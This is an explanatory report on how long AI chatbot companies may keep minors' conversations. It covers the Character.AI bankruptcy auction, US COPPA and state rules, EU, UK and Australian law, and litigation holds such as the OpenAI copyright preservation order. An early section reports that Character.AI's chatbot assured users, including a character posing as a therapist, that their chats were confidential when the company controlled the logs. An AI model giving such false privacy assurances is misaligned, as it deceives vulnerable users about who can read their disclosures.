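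Many of the minors' conversations were also old. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18 on November 24, 2025, according to a complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General. If the ban worked, any open-ended chats in minors' accounts were more than a year old by the auction on December 1, 2026. The company had a reason to keep those accounts open, because minors could still use other features, such as Stories, in which they set up scenarios between AI characters. Lawsuits and investigations may also have required it to preserve some chats, but neither reason required it to offer the chats to a buyer.

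### What Character.AI had told its users

Users had some reason to believe their conversations were private. When people asked the chatbot whether it would share their chats, it said it would not without their explicit permission and called itself "a safe, confidential space". *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, quoted this answer in a court filing. Jones describes a test by two consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay between them. The character could not keep this promise because the company controlled the logs.

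Character.AI's privacy policy told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to the Illinois Attorney General. But the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal data if someone bought the business. The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it on July 1, 2026, when the company was already looking for a buyer. The Trustee wanted the company to show what earlier versions had said and how it had told users about the changes.

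A 13-year-old who asked a chatbot character whether their chats were private got a clear but false assurance that they were. To learn the truth, the child would have had to find a clause about corporate sales in a separate document.

### The objections to the sale

In October 2026, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone buying Character.AI and its users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the contract template the company published the next month contained none of them. The states would have to get any protections from the court or through negotiations with the buyer.

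On November 14, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to open the bidding for the app and the data at $10 million in cash. According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, the bidder had existed for one day. Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential, arguing that disclosure would reveal the backer's investment strategy.

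The contract the two companies signed on November 16 protected the buyer better than it protected users. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Character.AI's statements in the contract about users' consent, age checks and its treatment of minors expired when the sale closed. The buyer accepted no specific privacy or safety duties after that. The contract also required a court order that would let the chats move without anyone's further consent and free the buyer from liability for earlier conversations, even though those chats could be evidence of past harm.

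The coalition, which had grown to 42 attorneys general, objected to this deal. They argued that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor users' requests to delete their data, and could resell the data without telling users or the court. They also argued that federal law requires a parent's verified consent before a company gives anyone else the data of a user under 13. They asked the court to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

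The law is less clear than either side suggests. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley in October that the old privacy policy would bind a buyer unless users agreed to change it. The company later published the terms of the deal, and the attorneys general reached a different conclusion from them. Even if Saubestre is right, a buyer could offer users an incentive to accept a weaker policy, and some users probably would accept.

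The court also ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect users' privacy. The US Trustee and the states had pushed for one, and the Trustee selected Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the ombudsman's review covers user accounts, chat data, sensitive personal information and AI-related assets.

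Thomson and the Trustee both objected to Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, but withdrew their objections after the company revealed its backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. The judge then approved the bidder, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. That decision let Smirks and Pangs lead the bidding but did not approve the transfer of the chats.

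### The company's reply

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

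Character.AI denies that it is selling user data "to a data buyer". It says the new owner will keep the platform running and needs the data so that users can still open their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also says the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them.

The argument about continuity has some merit, since many adults would be upset to lose years of conversations and a company can't offer chat histories without keeping the chats. But a buyer that runs the app could also use those conversations for training or advertising unless the court or the final contract prevents it. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards, but the announcement includes no specific limits on reuse.

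Excluding minors' accounts from the sale meets one of the states' main demands, though perhaps not completely. According to Hong, the states argued that the company could not sell chats that users wrote as minors, but the company's promise covers the accounts of under-18 users. Someone who confided in a character at 16 may now be 18, and under a literal reading of the announcement, their old chats could go to the buyer. The chats of a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 could also be sold, unless the company has worked out their real age.

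The sale also includes AI models that Character.AI trained on users' conversations. Excluding a minor's account from the sale would not remove the effect of that minor's conversations on a model. The states asked the judge to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data, and cited cases in which the FTC had ordered companies to destroy models. Jones reports that, according to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer it had records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are complete, the ombudsman or the court could use them to identify the affected models.

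### What happens to the minors' records?

As of December 5, 2026, the court had not approved the sale. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider it on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete the sale around December 31. The attorneys general could still win further limits on what the buyer receives or how it uses the data.

Character.AI's announcement includes no plan for the excluded records of minors, which would stay with a bankrupt company that no longer runs an app. At least seven families have sued Character.AI over suicides or other mental health harms, according to Smalley, and dozens of states are investigating it. The excluded records may contain evidence for the cases that are still open.

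If the company deletes the records too soon, families and investigators could lose the best evidence of what its chatbots told minors. If it keeps all of them, the private conversations from about two million accounts would stay with a company that may have little money or staff to protect them. The court could order the company to keep only the records that matter to known cases, but this could also erase the chats of children whose parents don't yet know that anything happened.

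Giella says users can export their data or delete their accounts through the app or website. A family that suspects a character harmed its child could export its own copy before the sale closes, rather than rely on a bankrupt company to keep one.

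## What do privacy laws require companies to delete?

Whether Character.AI must delete the minors' records it left out of the sale depends partly on how old the users were. The main US privacy law for young people protects only children under 13, while European, British and Australian rules also cover teenagers. None of these laws sets a number of days after which a company must delete a child's chats, but they generally require the company to justify how long it keeps them. A company can keep some conversations for safety reviews, but it can't keep everything forever in case it proves useful.

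### Whom the US children's privacy rule covers

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, and the FTC enforces it through a rule. In 2025 the FTC amended the rule for the first time since 2013. The changes became enforceable on April 22, 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026).

eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* applies to a commercial service if it is directed to children or if its operator actually knows that it is collecting personal information from a child. Bondu's talking dinosaur is clearly directed to children. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT usually has to comply only when the company knows that a particular user is under 13, and the FTC does not require general-audience services to investigate their users' ages. Many children's logs therefore probably fall outside the rule.

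The FTC has tried to make age checks less risky for companies. In February 2026 it announced that it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience or mixed-audience services that collect personal information solely to determine a user's age, if they meet certain conditions. One condition, according to Loeb & Loeb, is that they delete the information once the check is complete.

Under COPPA, personal information includes a child's name, voice, photograph and IP address, along with anything else the company collects online from the child and combines with such an identifier. A message about skipping lunch therefore counts if the company stores it with the child's email address. The FTC (2025) concluded that COPPA does not cover inferences drawn from sources other than the child, but this does not settle whether it covers a risk score that software calculates from the child's own messages.

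### The ban on indefinite retention

A company may keep a child's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which it collected the information. It must then delete the information, and it may never keep it indefinitely. The company must also publish a written retention policy in its online privacy notice, stating the purposes for which it collects the information, its business need for keeping it, and when it will delete it.

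To delete personal information under COPPA, a company must remove it so that it no longer exists in retrievable form and nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business. Hiding a chat from the user's history or moving it to an archive that safety reviewers can search doesn't meet this definition. The definition covers only personal information, so a company that removed everything connecting a conversation to the child could arguably keep the rest for a safety audit.

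OpenAI's usual practice of keeping a chat until the user deletes it would be hard to defend for a user it knew was 11. If the child never came back, OpenAI could end up keeping the chat for decades. The FTC says a company may instead keep the data for a specific time after the child last used the service, if it has a business need and explains this in its policy. *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices*, from the law firm Fenwick, gives companies the same advice and adds that the stated periods must be "reasonable and specific".

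The FTC did not define "indefinitely", however. McDermott's *FTC issues COPPA Policy Statement* reports that Commissioner Andrew Ferguson criticized this omission, which could let a company choose an excessively long period and still comply. A company that kept children's chats for 50 years would have to show that it reasonably needed them that long, and it seems unlikely that it could. But the FTC would have to argue this case by case. McDermott also thinks the FTC could reconsider the ban on keeping data indefinitely.

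### Does a safety archive fit?

Suppose a company wants to keep an 11-year-old's conversations for six months so that reviewers can investigate complaints about dangerous advice. Technology companies asked the FTC about similar archives while it was revising the rule. Google wanted flexibility to keep children's data for security and to comply with legal demands. Two trade groups, SIIA and TechNet, wanted the ban to include exceptions for data used to keep a service safe and suitable for a user's age.

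The FTC refused to let companies keep data indefinitely for any of these purposes, but said they could set reasonable retention periods if they stated them in their policies. A six-month safety archive can therefore be lawful.

The FTC also rejected a stricter limit proposed by EPIC, which would have let companies keep data only as long as reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the service the child or parent requested. This wording might have ruled out the archive, because a child who asks for help with fractions has not requested a safety review. The FTC considered the rule's other limits sufficient.

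The FTC also dropped a phrase from its draft that would have barred keeping data for a "secondary purpose". The American Civil Liberties Union had warned that the draft could prevent uses that improve privacy and security. The FTC replied that a company may have several purposes if it discloses them all. A company whose notice mentions only answering questions can't later keep those chats for safety reviews.

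The company also needs permission to collect the conversation in the first place. It must normally get a parent's consent, and the exceptions related to safety are much narrower than they sound:

| Purpose | What a company may collect without a parent's prior consent |
|---|---|
| Protecting a child's safety | The names and online contact details of the child and parent |
| Protecting the service's security, taking precautions against liability, answering a court, or helping the police where other laws allow it | The child's name and online contact details |
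| Supporting the service's internal operations | A persistent identifier, such as an IP address, and no other personal information |
| Answering a child's spoken request | A recording of the child's voice, which the company must delete immediately after answering |

None of these exceptions would let a company store the full conversation with the child's identity attached. A company could use the first one to contact the parent of a child in danger, but not to build an archive of what the child wrote.

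The parental consent exception for "internal operations" covers only the identifier, even though the definition of that term includes protecting the security or integrity of the user and ensuring legal compliance. The definition is more useful when a company hires outside safety reviewers. If they use the chats only to support the service's internal operations, sending them the chats does not count as a disclosure that needs a parent's separate consent. A company does need this consent to give a child's data to a third party to train AI, which the FTC considers a separate purpose.

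With limited exceptions, the definition also bars companies from using information collected for internal operations to contact a specific person or "amass a profile" on them. Reviewers could check a batch of chats for dangerous diet advice under this definition, but a growing file on one child's fears and habits would be much harder to justify.

A safety archive of chats with children under 13 is probably lawful if the company tells parents about the safety reviews, gets their consent, and deletes the chats on time. But COPPA lets parents order the company to delete their child's information even after they have consented, and it has no exception for safety reviews.

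If a company learns that a user is 11 and started using its chatbot without a parent's consent, COPPA gives it no general permission to keep the conversation as safety evidence. Unless a legal hold applies, prompt deletion is probably the company's safest course, but it could destroy the only record of what the chatbot told the child.

### Alexa, Kurbo and orders to destroy models

The FTC was suing companies for keeping children's data too long even before it amended the rule. Its best-known case involved Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, on which more than 800,000 children had their own profiles, according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids' Privacy Violations*. The government alleged in 2023 that Amazon kept these children's voice recordings indefinitely, even when a profile was inactive, and used them to improve Alexa's algorithm. It also accused Amazon of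 failing to delete recordings when parents asked.

Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and accept a permanent injunction, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The settlement also required the company to delete children's inactive accounts. Samuel Levine, who then led the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that "COPPA does not allow companies to keep children's data forever for any reason". The words "for any reason" would make it hard for a chatbot company to defend a permanent archive as a safety measure.

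The FTC had gone further in 2022 in its case against Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, and its owner WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that the companies collected data from children under 13 without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, and kept the data indefinitely. Under the settlement, the companies had to pay $1.5 million, delete the illegally collected data, and destroy any models or algorithms they had developed with it.

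An order like this covers the trained model as well as the stored data. The FTC had used the same remedy in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial recognition models on its users' pictures. Its settlement with Ring required the company to delete models and algorithms derived from videos that employees had unlawfully reviewed.

The Alexa order was milder. According to the FTC, it barred Amazon from using children's information, voice recordings or location data to create or improve a data product after a customer had told it to delete them. That protected families who asked for deletion, but Amazon could keep benefiting from much of what Alexa had already learned.

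Having to destroy a large model could cost a chatbot company far more than $25 million. That risk gives companies a strong reason to keep children's chats out of training data, including data for safety classifiers. A company that trained a self-harm detector on illegally collected chats might have to destroy a tool that was protecting other children.

All these cases ended in settlements, so no court decided exactly how long a company may keep data. The companies also allegedly kept data indefinitely, so the cases are weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a carefully limited safety archive.

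### The gap between 13 and 17

COPPA covers only children under 13, so it would not protect the 14-year-old who asked ChatGPT about his meals, and it did not cover Sewell Setzer at 14 or Adam Raine at 16. The FTC can still act against a company that misleads teenagers about their data, but no federal rule gives teenagers' chats the protection COPPA gives younger children's.

California's main privacy law requires businesses to tell users of any age how long they will keep each category of personal information, or how they will decide. They may not keep the information longer than reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. Users can also request deletion, with exceptions for needs such as security and legal compliance.

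New York has stricter rules for teenagers. Since June 2025, its Child Data Protection Act has required covered services to get consent from users aged 13 to 17 before processing their personal data, unless the processing is strictly necessary for a listed purpose. Internal business operations are a listed purpose, but the law excludes research and development from that category. A safety audit could arguably count as either, so a company would have to describe its audits carefully and keep them separate from product research.

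More state laws may follow. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states this year. Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, would restrict the use of data for training and limit how companies collect or share it. Not every bill on the list deals with stored conversations, but a company operating nationwide may face different rules for a teenager's chats depending on where the teenager lives.

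### What the Youth AI Privacy Act would change

The Youth AI Privacy Act, S. 4199, would create a national standard for everyone under 18. In August 2026 Senator Markey proposed a substitute, which the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee considered. Under this version, a chatbot could normally use a known minor's personal data to shape its replies only during the current session. A session would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after it began, whichever came first. Parents could extend a session to as many as 30 days.

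The limits in Markey's text restrict what the chatbot can use in a reply, not how long the company can store the conversation. The text sets no retention period and does not require companies to publish one. Its limits are easy to mistake for deletion deadlines. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, described the bill as addressing how long a chatbot may "retain and use memory", according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

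The bill may still require deletion, because it bans processing a minor's messages except for permitted purposes. It defines processing to include "otherwise handling" data, which probably covers storage. If so, a company would have to delete a chat that it no longer needed for a permitted purpose. But those purposes include testing for, identifying and addressing risks of harm, and the company could claim that an old chat might still help with a future test. Without a deadline for deletion, regulators would have to prove that the claim was unreasonable.

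Elsewhere, the text could restrict safety work more than its sponsors may intend. The exceptions for finding and addressing harm apply to the limits on training and on processing messages, but not to the session limit. If a 15-year-old wrote about suicide and returned a week later, a company might not be able to use the earlier conversation to make the chatbot more careful. The session limit would also stop the chatbot from using what a teenager had confided to deepen emotional dependence. That is a reasonable aim, but the limit does not distinguish between the two uses.

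The bill also bans profiling minors, which it defines as processing data to detect and classify a user's personality and behavioral characteristics. This ban has no safety exception either. A company could probably still flag a dangerous conversation, but keeping a lasting suicide-risk score on a teenager's account might count as profiling.

Privacy advocates disagree about the bill. EPIC supports it, but Maddie Daly of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes its approach. In *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox* (2026), she argues that protecting only minors' data would require companies to collect more data. Markey's text tries to prevent this by stating that companies need not collect extra information about age or introduce age verification. But they could be liable if they should have known from the circumstances that a user was a minor, so some would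 probably check everyone's age anyway. Protecting users of every age would avoid this problem, but the law would be broader and more contested.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act by voice vote on August 5, 2026, with Senator Markey's substitute amendment and four amendments from other senators. Markey's office called the vote evidence of bipartisan support in *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). But EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee weakened or removed some provisions, including families' right to sue.

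By late August, the full U.S. Senate had not voted on the bill. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that the bill also competes with a package of online safety bills that the House has passed and several senators consider "toothless". The bill's safety exceptions for companies and its limits protecting teenagers are therefore not yet in force.

### Europe, the UK and Australia

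The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people of every age. Article 5 limits how much personal data companies collect, what they use it for and how long they keep it, and it requires them to be able to prove that they comply. A company that keeps teenagers' flagged chats for a year needs a reason for that period. It may keep data longer if it uses the data solely for scientific research or statistics, with safeguards, but it can't keep its whole chat archive just by labeling it research.

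Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some cases, such as when the company no longer needs it or when the user withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping it. One ground specifically covers data that an online service collected from a child on the basis of consent. According to the regulation's introductory text, people can still use this right as adults. Someone who confided in a chatbot at 13 could therefore ask the company at 25 to erase the conversation.

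The right has exceptions, including for legal claims and for records that another law requires the company to keep, but no general exception for safety. A company might argue that it has a legitimate interest in reviewing dangerous conversations, but it would have to weigh that interest against the user's rights, especially if the user is a child. Chats about eating disorders or suicide also contain health data, for which the company would need explicit consent or another specific legal ground in addition to a legitimate interest.

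The UK has kept most of these rules since leaving the EU. Its data protection law lets companies use sensitive data to protect someone under 18 from harm if they meet strict conditions, such as having a good reason for not getting consent. They must also have a policy document that explains how long they keep the data and how they erase it.

The UK's Children's Code, in full effect since September 2021, applies the law to online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Under the code, companies should collect and keep only the minimum data they need for the parts of a service that a child is "actively and knowingly" using. A child who asks for help with an essay is knowingly using the chatbot, but probably doesn't know that a safety archive exists. A company that wants to keep the chat would need to explain the archive in language the child can understand and show that it serves the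 child's best interests.

The regulator and courts must take the code into account when they decide whether a company has broken the law, but breaking the code is not automatically illegal. Under the code, protecting children counts as a compelling reason to share their data, so passing on evidence of grooming is easier to justify than storing thousands of ordinary homework chats.

Australia's privacy law requires companies to take reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify personal information they no longer need for a permitted purpose, unless a law or court order requires them to keep it. A company therefore needs a reason to keep a minor's chats. Reforms passed in 2024 did not create a general right to erasure, but they gave the privacy commissioner until December 10, 2026 to register a Children's Online Privacy Code. The code is to cover social media and many other online services that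 people under 18 are likely to use. It can add to the existing duties but can't weaken them.

### Two retention clauses

A chatbot company could put the following clause in its privacy notice:

> **Safety reviews.** If our software flags a conversation for a risk of serious harm, or a user or parent reports one, we keep the messages, their times, the chatbot version and a record of our response for 180 days. Our safety team needs these records to investigate because families may not discover a problem for months. We do not use them for advertising, to train our models or to build profiles of users. After 180 days we delete the records, along with any risk scores and any copies our contractors hold. If a law or court order requires us to keep something longer, we keep only what it covers and delete it when the requirement ends.

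This would probably satisfy COPPA's requirements for a retention policy, because it states a purpose, a business need and a deletion deadline. It also fits the principles in the GDPR and the British and Australian rules. The company would still need parents' consent for children under 13, a legal basis for using health data in Europe, and a way to handle deletion requests. It would also need evidence to justify keeping chats for 180 days, since regulators could reasonably ask why it did so if nearly all complaints arrived within 60.

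The clause may not help the mother who wants to know what ChatGPT told her son about his meals. If no classifier flagged the conversation and nobody reported it before he deleted it, the company would not have put it in the safety archive.

A second clause would keep his conversation, but it would probably break the rules:

> We may retain conversations and related information for as long as necessary to keep our users safe, improve our services and meet our legal obligations.

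If a company says it will keep a child's conversations and "related information" for "as long as necessary" to "improve our services", parents can't tell when it will delete anything. Improving services could include training a new model, and related information could include a risk score the child has never seen. The company could replace "as long as necessary" with "ten years", but it would still have to explain why it needed to keep a ten-year-old's homework questions until the child was 20.

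## What do other laws and courts require companies to keep?

The 180-day clause makes an exception for records that a law or court order requires the company to keep longer. A 2025 court order prevented OpenAI, for more than four months, from permanently deleting most users' ChatGPT conversations, because newspapers were suing it over copyright. Other laws require companies to keep much less, and some require only numbers.

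### How a lawsuit suspends deletion

In US federal courts, a company must preserve relevant evidence once someone sues it or it should reasonably expect a lawsuit. Lawyers call this a legal hold, and it doesn't need a judge's order. The company's lawyers work out which records might matter, and engineers exempt them from automatic deletion, often by copying them into separate storage.

Suppose the mother writes to OpenAI that ChatGPT gave her son dangerous advice about his meals and that she has hired a lawyer. OpenAI should now expect a lawsuit. If the boy deleted the conversation ten days ago but OpenAI hasn't erased it yet, the company should save it. A legal hold can't bring back a record that the company properly deleted before anyone complained.

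Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act when a company loses electronic evidence it should have kept, if the company didn't take "reasonable steps" to preserve the evidence and nothing can replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume the missing records were unfavorable to the company, require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

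A company that follows a short, published retention period therefore faces little legal risk for chats it deleted before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. The risk would be much greater if it shortened the period after the first families complained.

The duty to preserve evidence covers only what is relevant, and the effort has to be proportionate to the case. In a lawsuit about one child, a company would normally have to keep that child's account and its own records of how its safeguards worked. The duty usually wouldn't cover other children's conversations.

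### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organizations later brought similar cases. They accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles without permission. They also allege that people use ChatGPT to read articles without paying, which is why they wanted users' conversations.

In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused in January to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had still not told her whether it would do so without a court order. On May 13, she directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

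The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It also covered businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API, unless OpenAI had agreed to store nothing for them. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, were exempt, so OpenAI could still delete a university student's chats on a campus account on schedule. It had to keep the chats of a 14-year-old with a free account.

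OpenAI (2025) asked the district court to cancel the order. It argued that people confide their most private thoughts to ChatGPT because they can delete the conversations, and that full compliance would take months of engineering work. It already had tens of billions of conversations that users had not deleted, more than enough for a sample. It interpreted the newspapers as implicitly conceding that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved was irrelevant to their claims.

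The central question was whether deleted chats differ from the ones users keep. The newspapers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be more likely to delete their chats. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had no proof that anyone did this. On May 16, Wang refused to reconsider the order but asked for proposals on how to test whether the two groups of chats differed. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein also ruled against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

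Safety auditors face the same problem. Minors may be more likely to delete conversations about sex, self-harm or eating, so a sample of surviving chats could make a chatbot look safer than it is. An auditor could test this with a small random sample of recently deleted chats. Keeping every deleted chat indefinitely would harm privacy far more, and mostly the privacy of users who have nothing to do with the dispute.

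In October 2025, the two sides agreed to end the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats as of September 26, except for accounts linked to certain websites that the newspapers had named. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, apart from conversations originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also still had the ordinary duty to preserve evidence.

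OpenAI could therefore erase an Italian teenager's deleted chats from that summer but had to keep an American teenager's. OpenAI says the stored data run from April to September 2025. They probably start before the May order because OpenAI had not yet erased chats that users deleted in April.

These copies are of little use for child safety. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access them, and only to meet legal obligations. This protects users from employees who might snoop, but it also stops the company's safety team from searching the copies for dangerous diet advice. If the 14-year-old had deleted his chats in July 2025, a copy might still exist, but his mother would probably need a court's help to see it.

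### Twenty million conversations for the newspapers

The newspapers also wanted to examine chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. The dispute later narrowed to 20 million, which OpenAI had sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample left out business, education and API customers.

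OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample instead, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang considered sufficient: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order how the parties could use the material.

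According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026), Stein also considered users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phones were wiretapped, because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. This reasoning is harder to apply to minors. A 13-year-old who typed a secret into ChatGPT in 2023 did so voluntarily, but probably didn't understand that a newspaper's lawyers might one day read it. A random sample of 20 million consumer chats almost certainly includes some from minors, and nobody asked them or their parents for permission.

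OpenAI complied with the order. It says it ran the chats through a process intended to remove or mask private information, and that its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, after the sides had agreed on how to de-identify them. Anthropic has faced a similar demand in another lawsuit and, by its account, was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations.

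In July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They say the company hid for two years that it could search its training data and chat logs for their articles, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). CADE's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* reports that they also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of potentially relevant conversations or making them unsearchable, and that they want the court to find that the logs support their case. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false," according to O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026).

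As of early November, the court had not ruled on the main question, whether OpenAI infringed the newspapers' copyright, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

OpenAI could hand over chats from 2022 in this case only because it still had them, so a company that deletes old chats on a fixed schedule has less to surrender. But a company that deletes too much may face accusations like those the newspapers made. The safest time to set a short retention period is before the company can foresee any lawsuit.

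### Reports of child sexual abuse and police requests

US law requires companies to keep some records even when no one has sued them. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse, and preserve the contents of the report for one year. In the REPORT Act of 2024, Congress extended this period from 90 days because investigators often needed more time.

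Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot how to deal with a blackmailer and uploads a screenshot that includes an illegal image of him. Once the company knows about the image, it must report it and keep what it reported, even if the boy deletes the chat. It must also keep other reasonably accessible files that could give context, which may include the messages around the upload. The law requires the company to store this material securely and limit which employees can access it.

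The company may keep the material for more than a year, but only to reduce or prevent the sexual exploitation of children online. This law does not require the company to search for abuse, so a company that doesn't search may have little to report or preserve.

The law also leaves a large gap for chatbots because it mainly concerns images and videos, along with crimes such as trafficking a child or enticing one into sexual activity. When a chatbot writes sexual messages to a 14-year-old, there may be no illegal image and no human offender. The exchanges Megan Garcia described to the Senate, however harmful, would therefore probably not have triggered this duty.

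Police can also ask a company to preserve particular records while they seek a warrant or other court order. The Stored Communications Act requires covered providers to keep the records for 90 days, and police can renew the request for another 90. The company doesn't hand anything over at this stage. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). That is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

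### The EU's six-month minimum

The EU AI Act is easy to misread as a general duty to keep chats for six months. Three of its articles deal with logs:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The company that develops a high-risk AI system | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The same company | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
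| 26 | An organization that uses the system | Keep the logs under its control on the same terms |

The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, and the Act specifically mentions data protection law. The logs record events chosen to help people spot risks and monitor the system. For some systems, a time, a version number and an error code might be enough, without the text of a conversation.

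These articles probably don't cover most consumer chatbots, because the Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended purpose. The listed purposes include deciding who gets into a school and evaluating what students have learned. A system that a school uses to grade essays would normally be high-risk, but ChatGPT normally would not, even if a student asks it to comment on the same essay. A talking toy that contains AI could be high-risk if EU law requires an outside safety assessment of the toy.

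The high-risk duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026 for most of the listed purposes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to December 2027 at the latest. Whatever the start date, a company can't rely on Article 19 to justify keeping the chats of a general-purpose chatbot.

### Regulators that ask for numbers

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referring users to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must give the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with the number of referrals they made in the previous calendar year and a description of their protocols.

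SB 243 bars operators from including identifiers or personal information in these reports. A company can count its crisis referrals without keeping the conversations. Its software can add one to a counter each time it shows a user a crisis line, and record nothing else. A similar Washington State law, passed in 2026 and effective in January 2027, requires operators to publish their yearly number of crisis referrals.

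A count of referrals protects privacy well, but an auditor can't learn much about safety from it. If a company reports 40,000 referrals one year and 20,000 the next, its users may be doing better, or its classifier may be missing half of the cases. Like the totals in the Raine case, the count also doesn't show what the chatbot wrote after each referral. SB 243 doesn't require anyone to keep the sample of conversations that an auditor would need to interpret the count.

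In September 2025 the FTC also ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, enforce their age limits, make money from engagement, and use or share personal information from conversations. It used a power that lets it study an industry without investigating a particular violation.

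In its published list of questions, the FTC doesn't ask for users' chats or tell the companies to keep them all. But a company that claims to monitor harm to minors needs some evidence for its answer, and test results and dated counts would often be enough. The FTC does not appear to have published findings from the study, so it is hard to tell what evidence the companies had.

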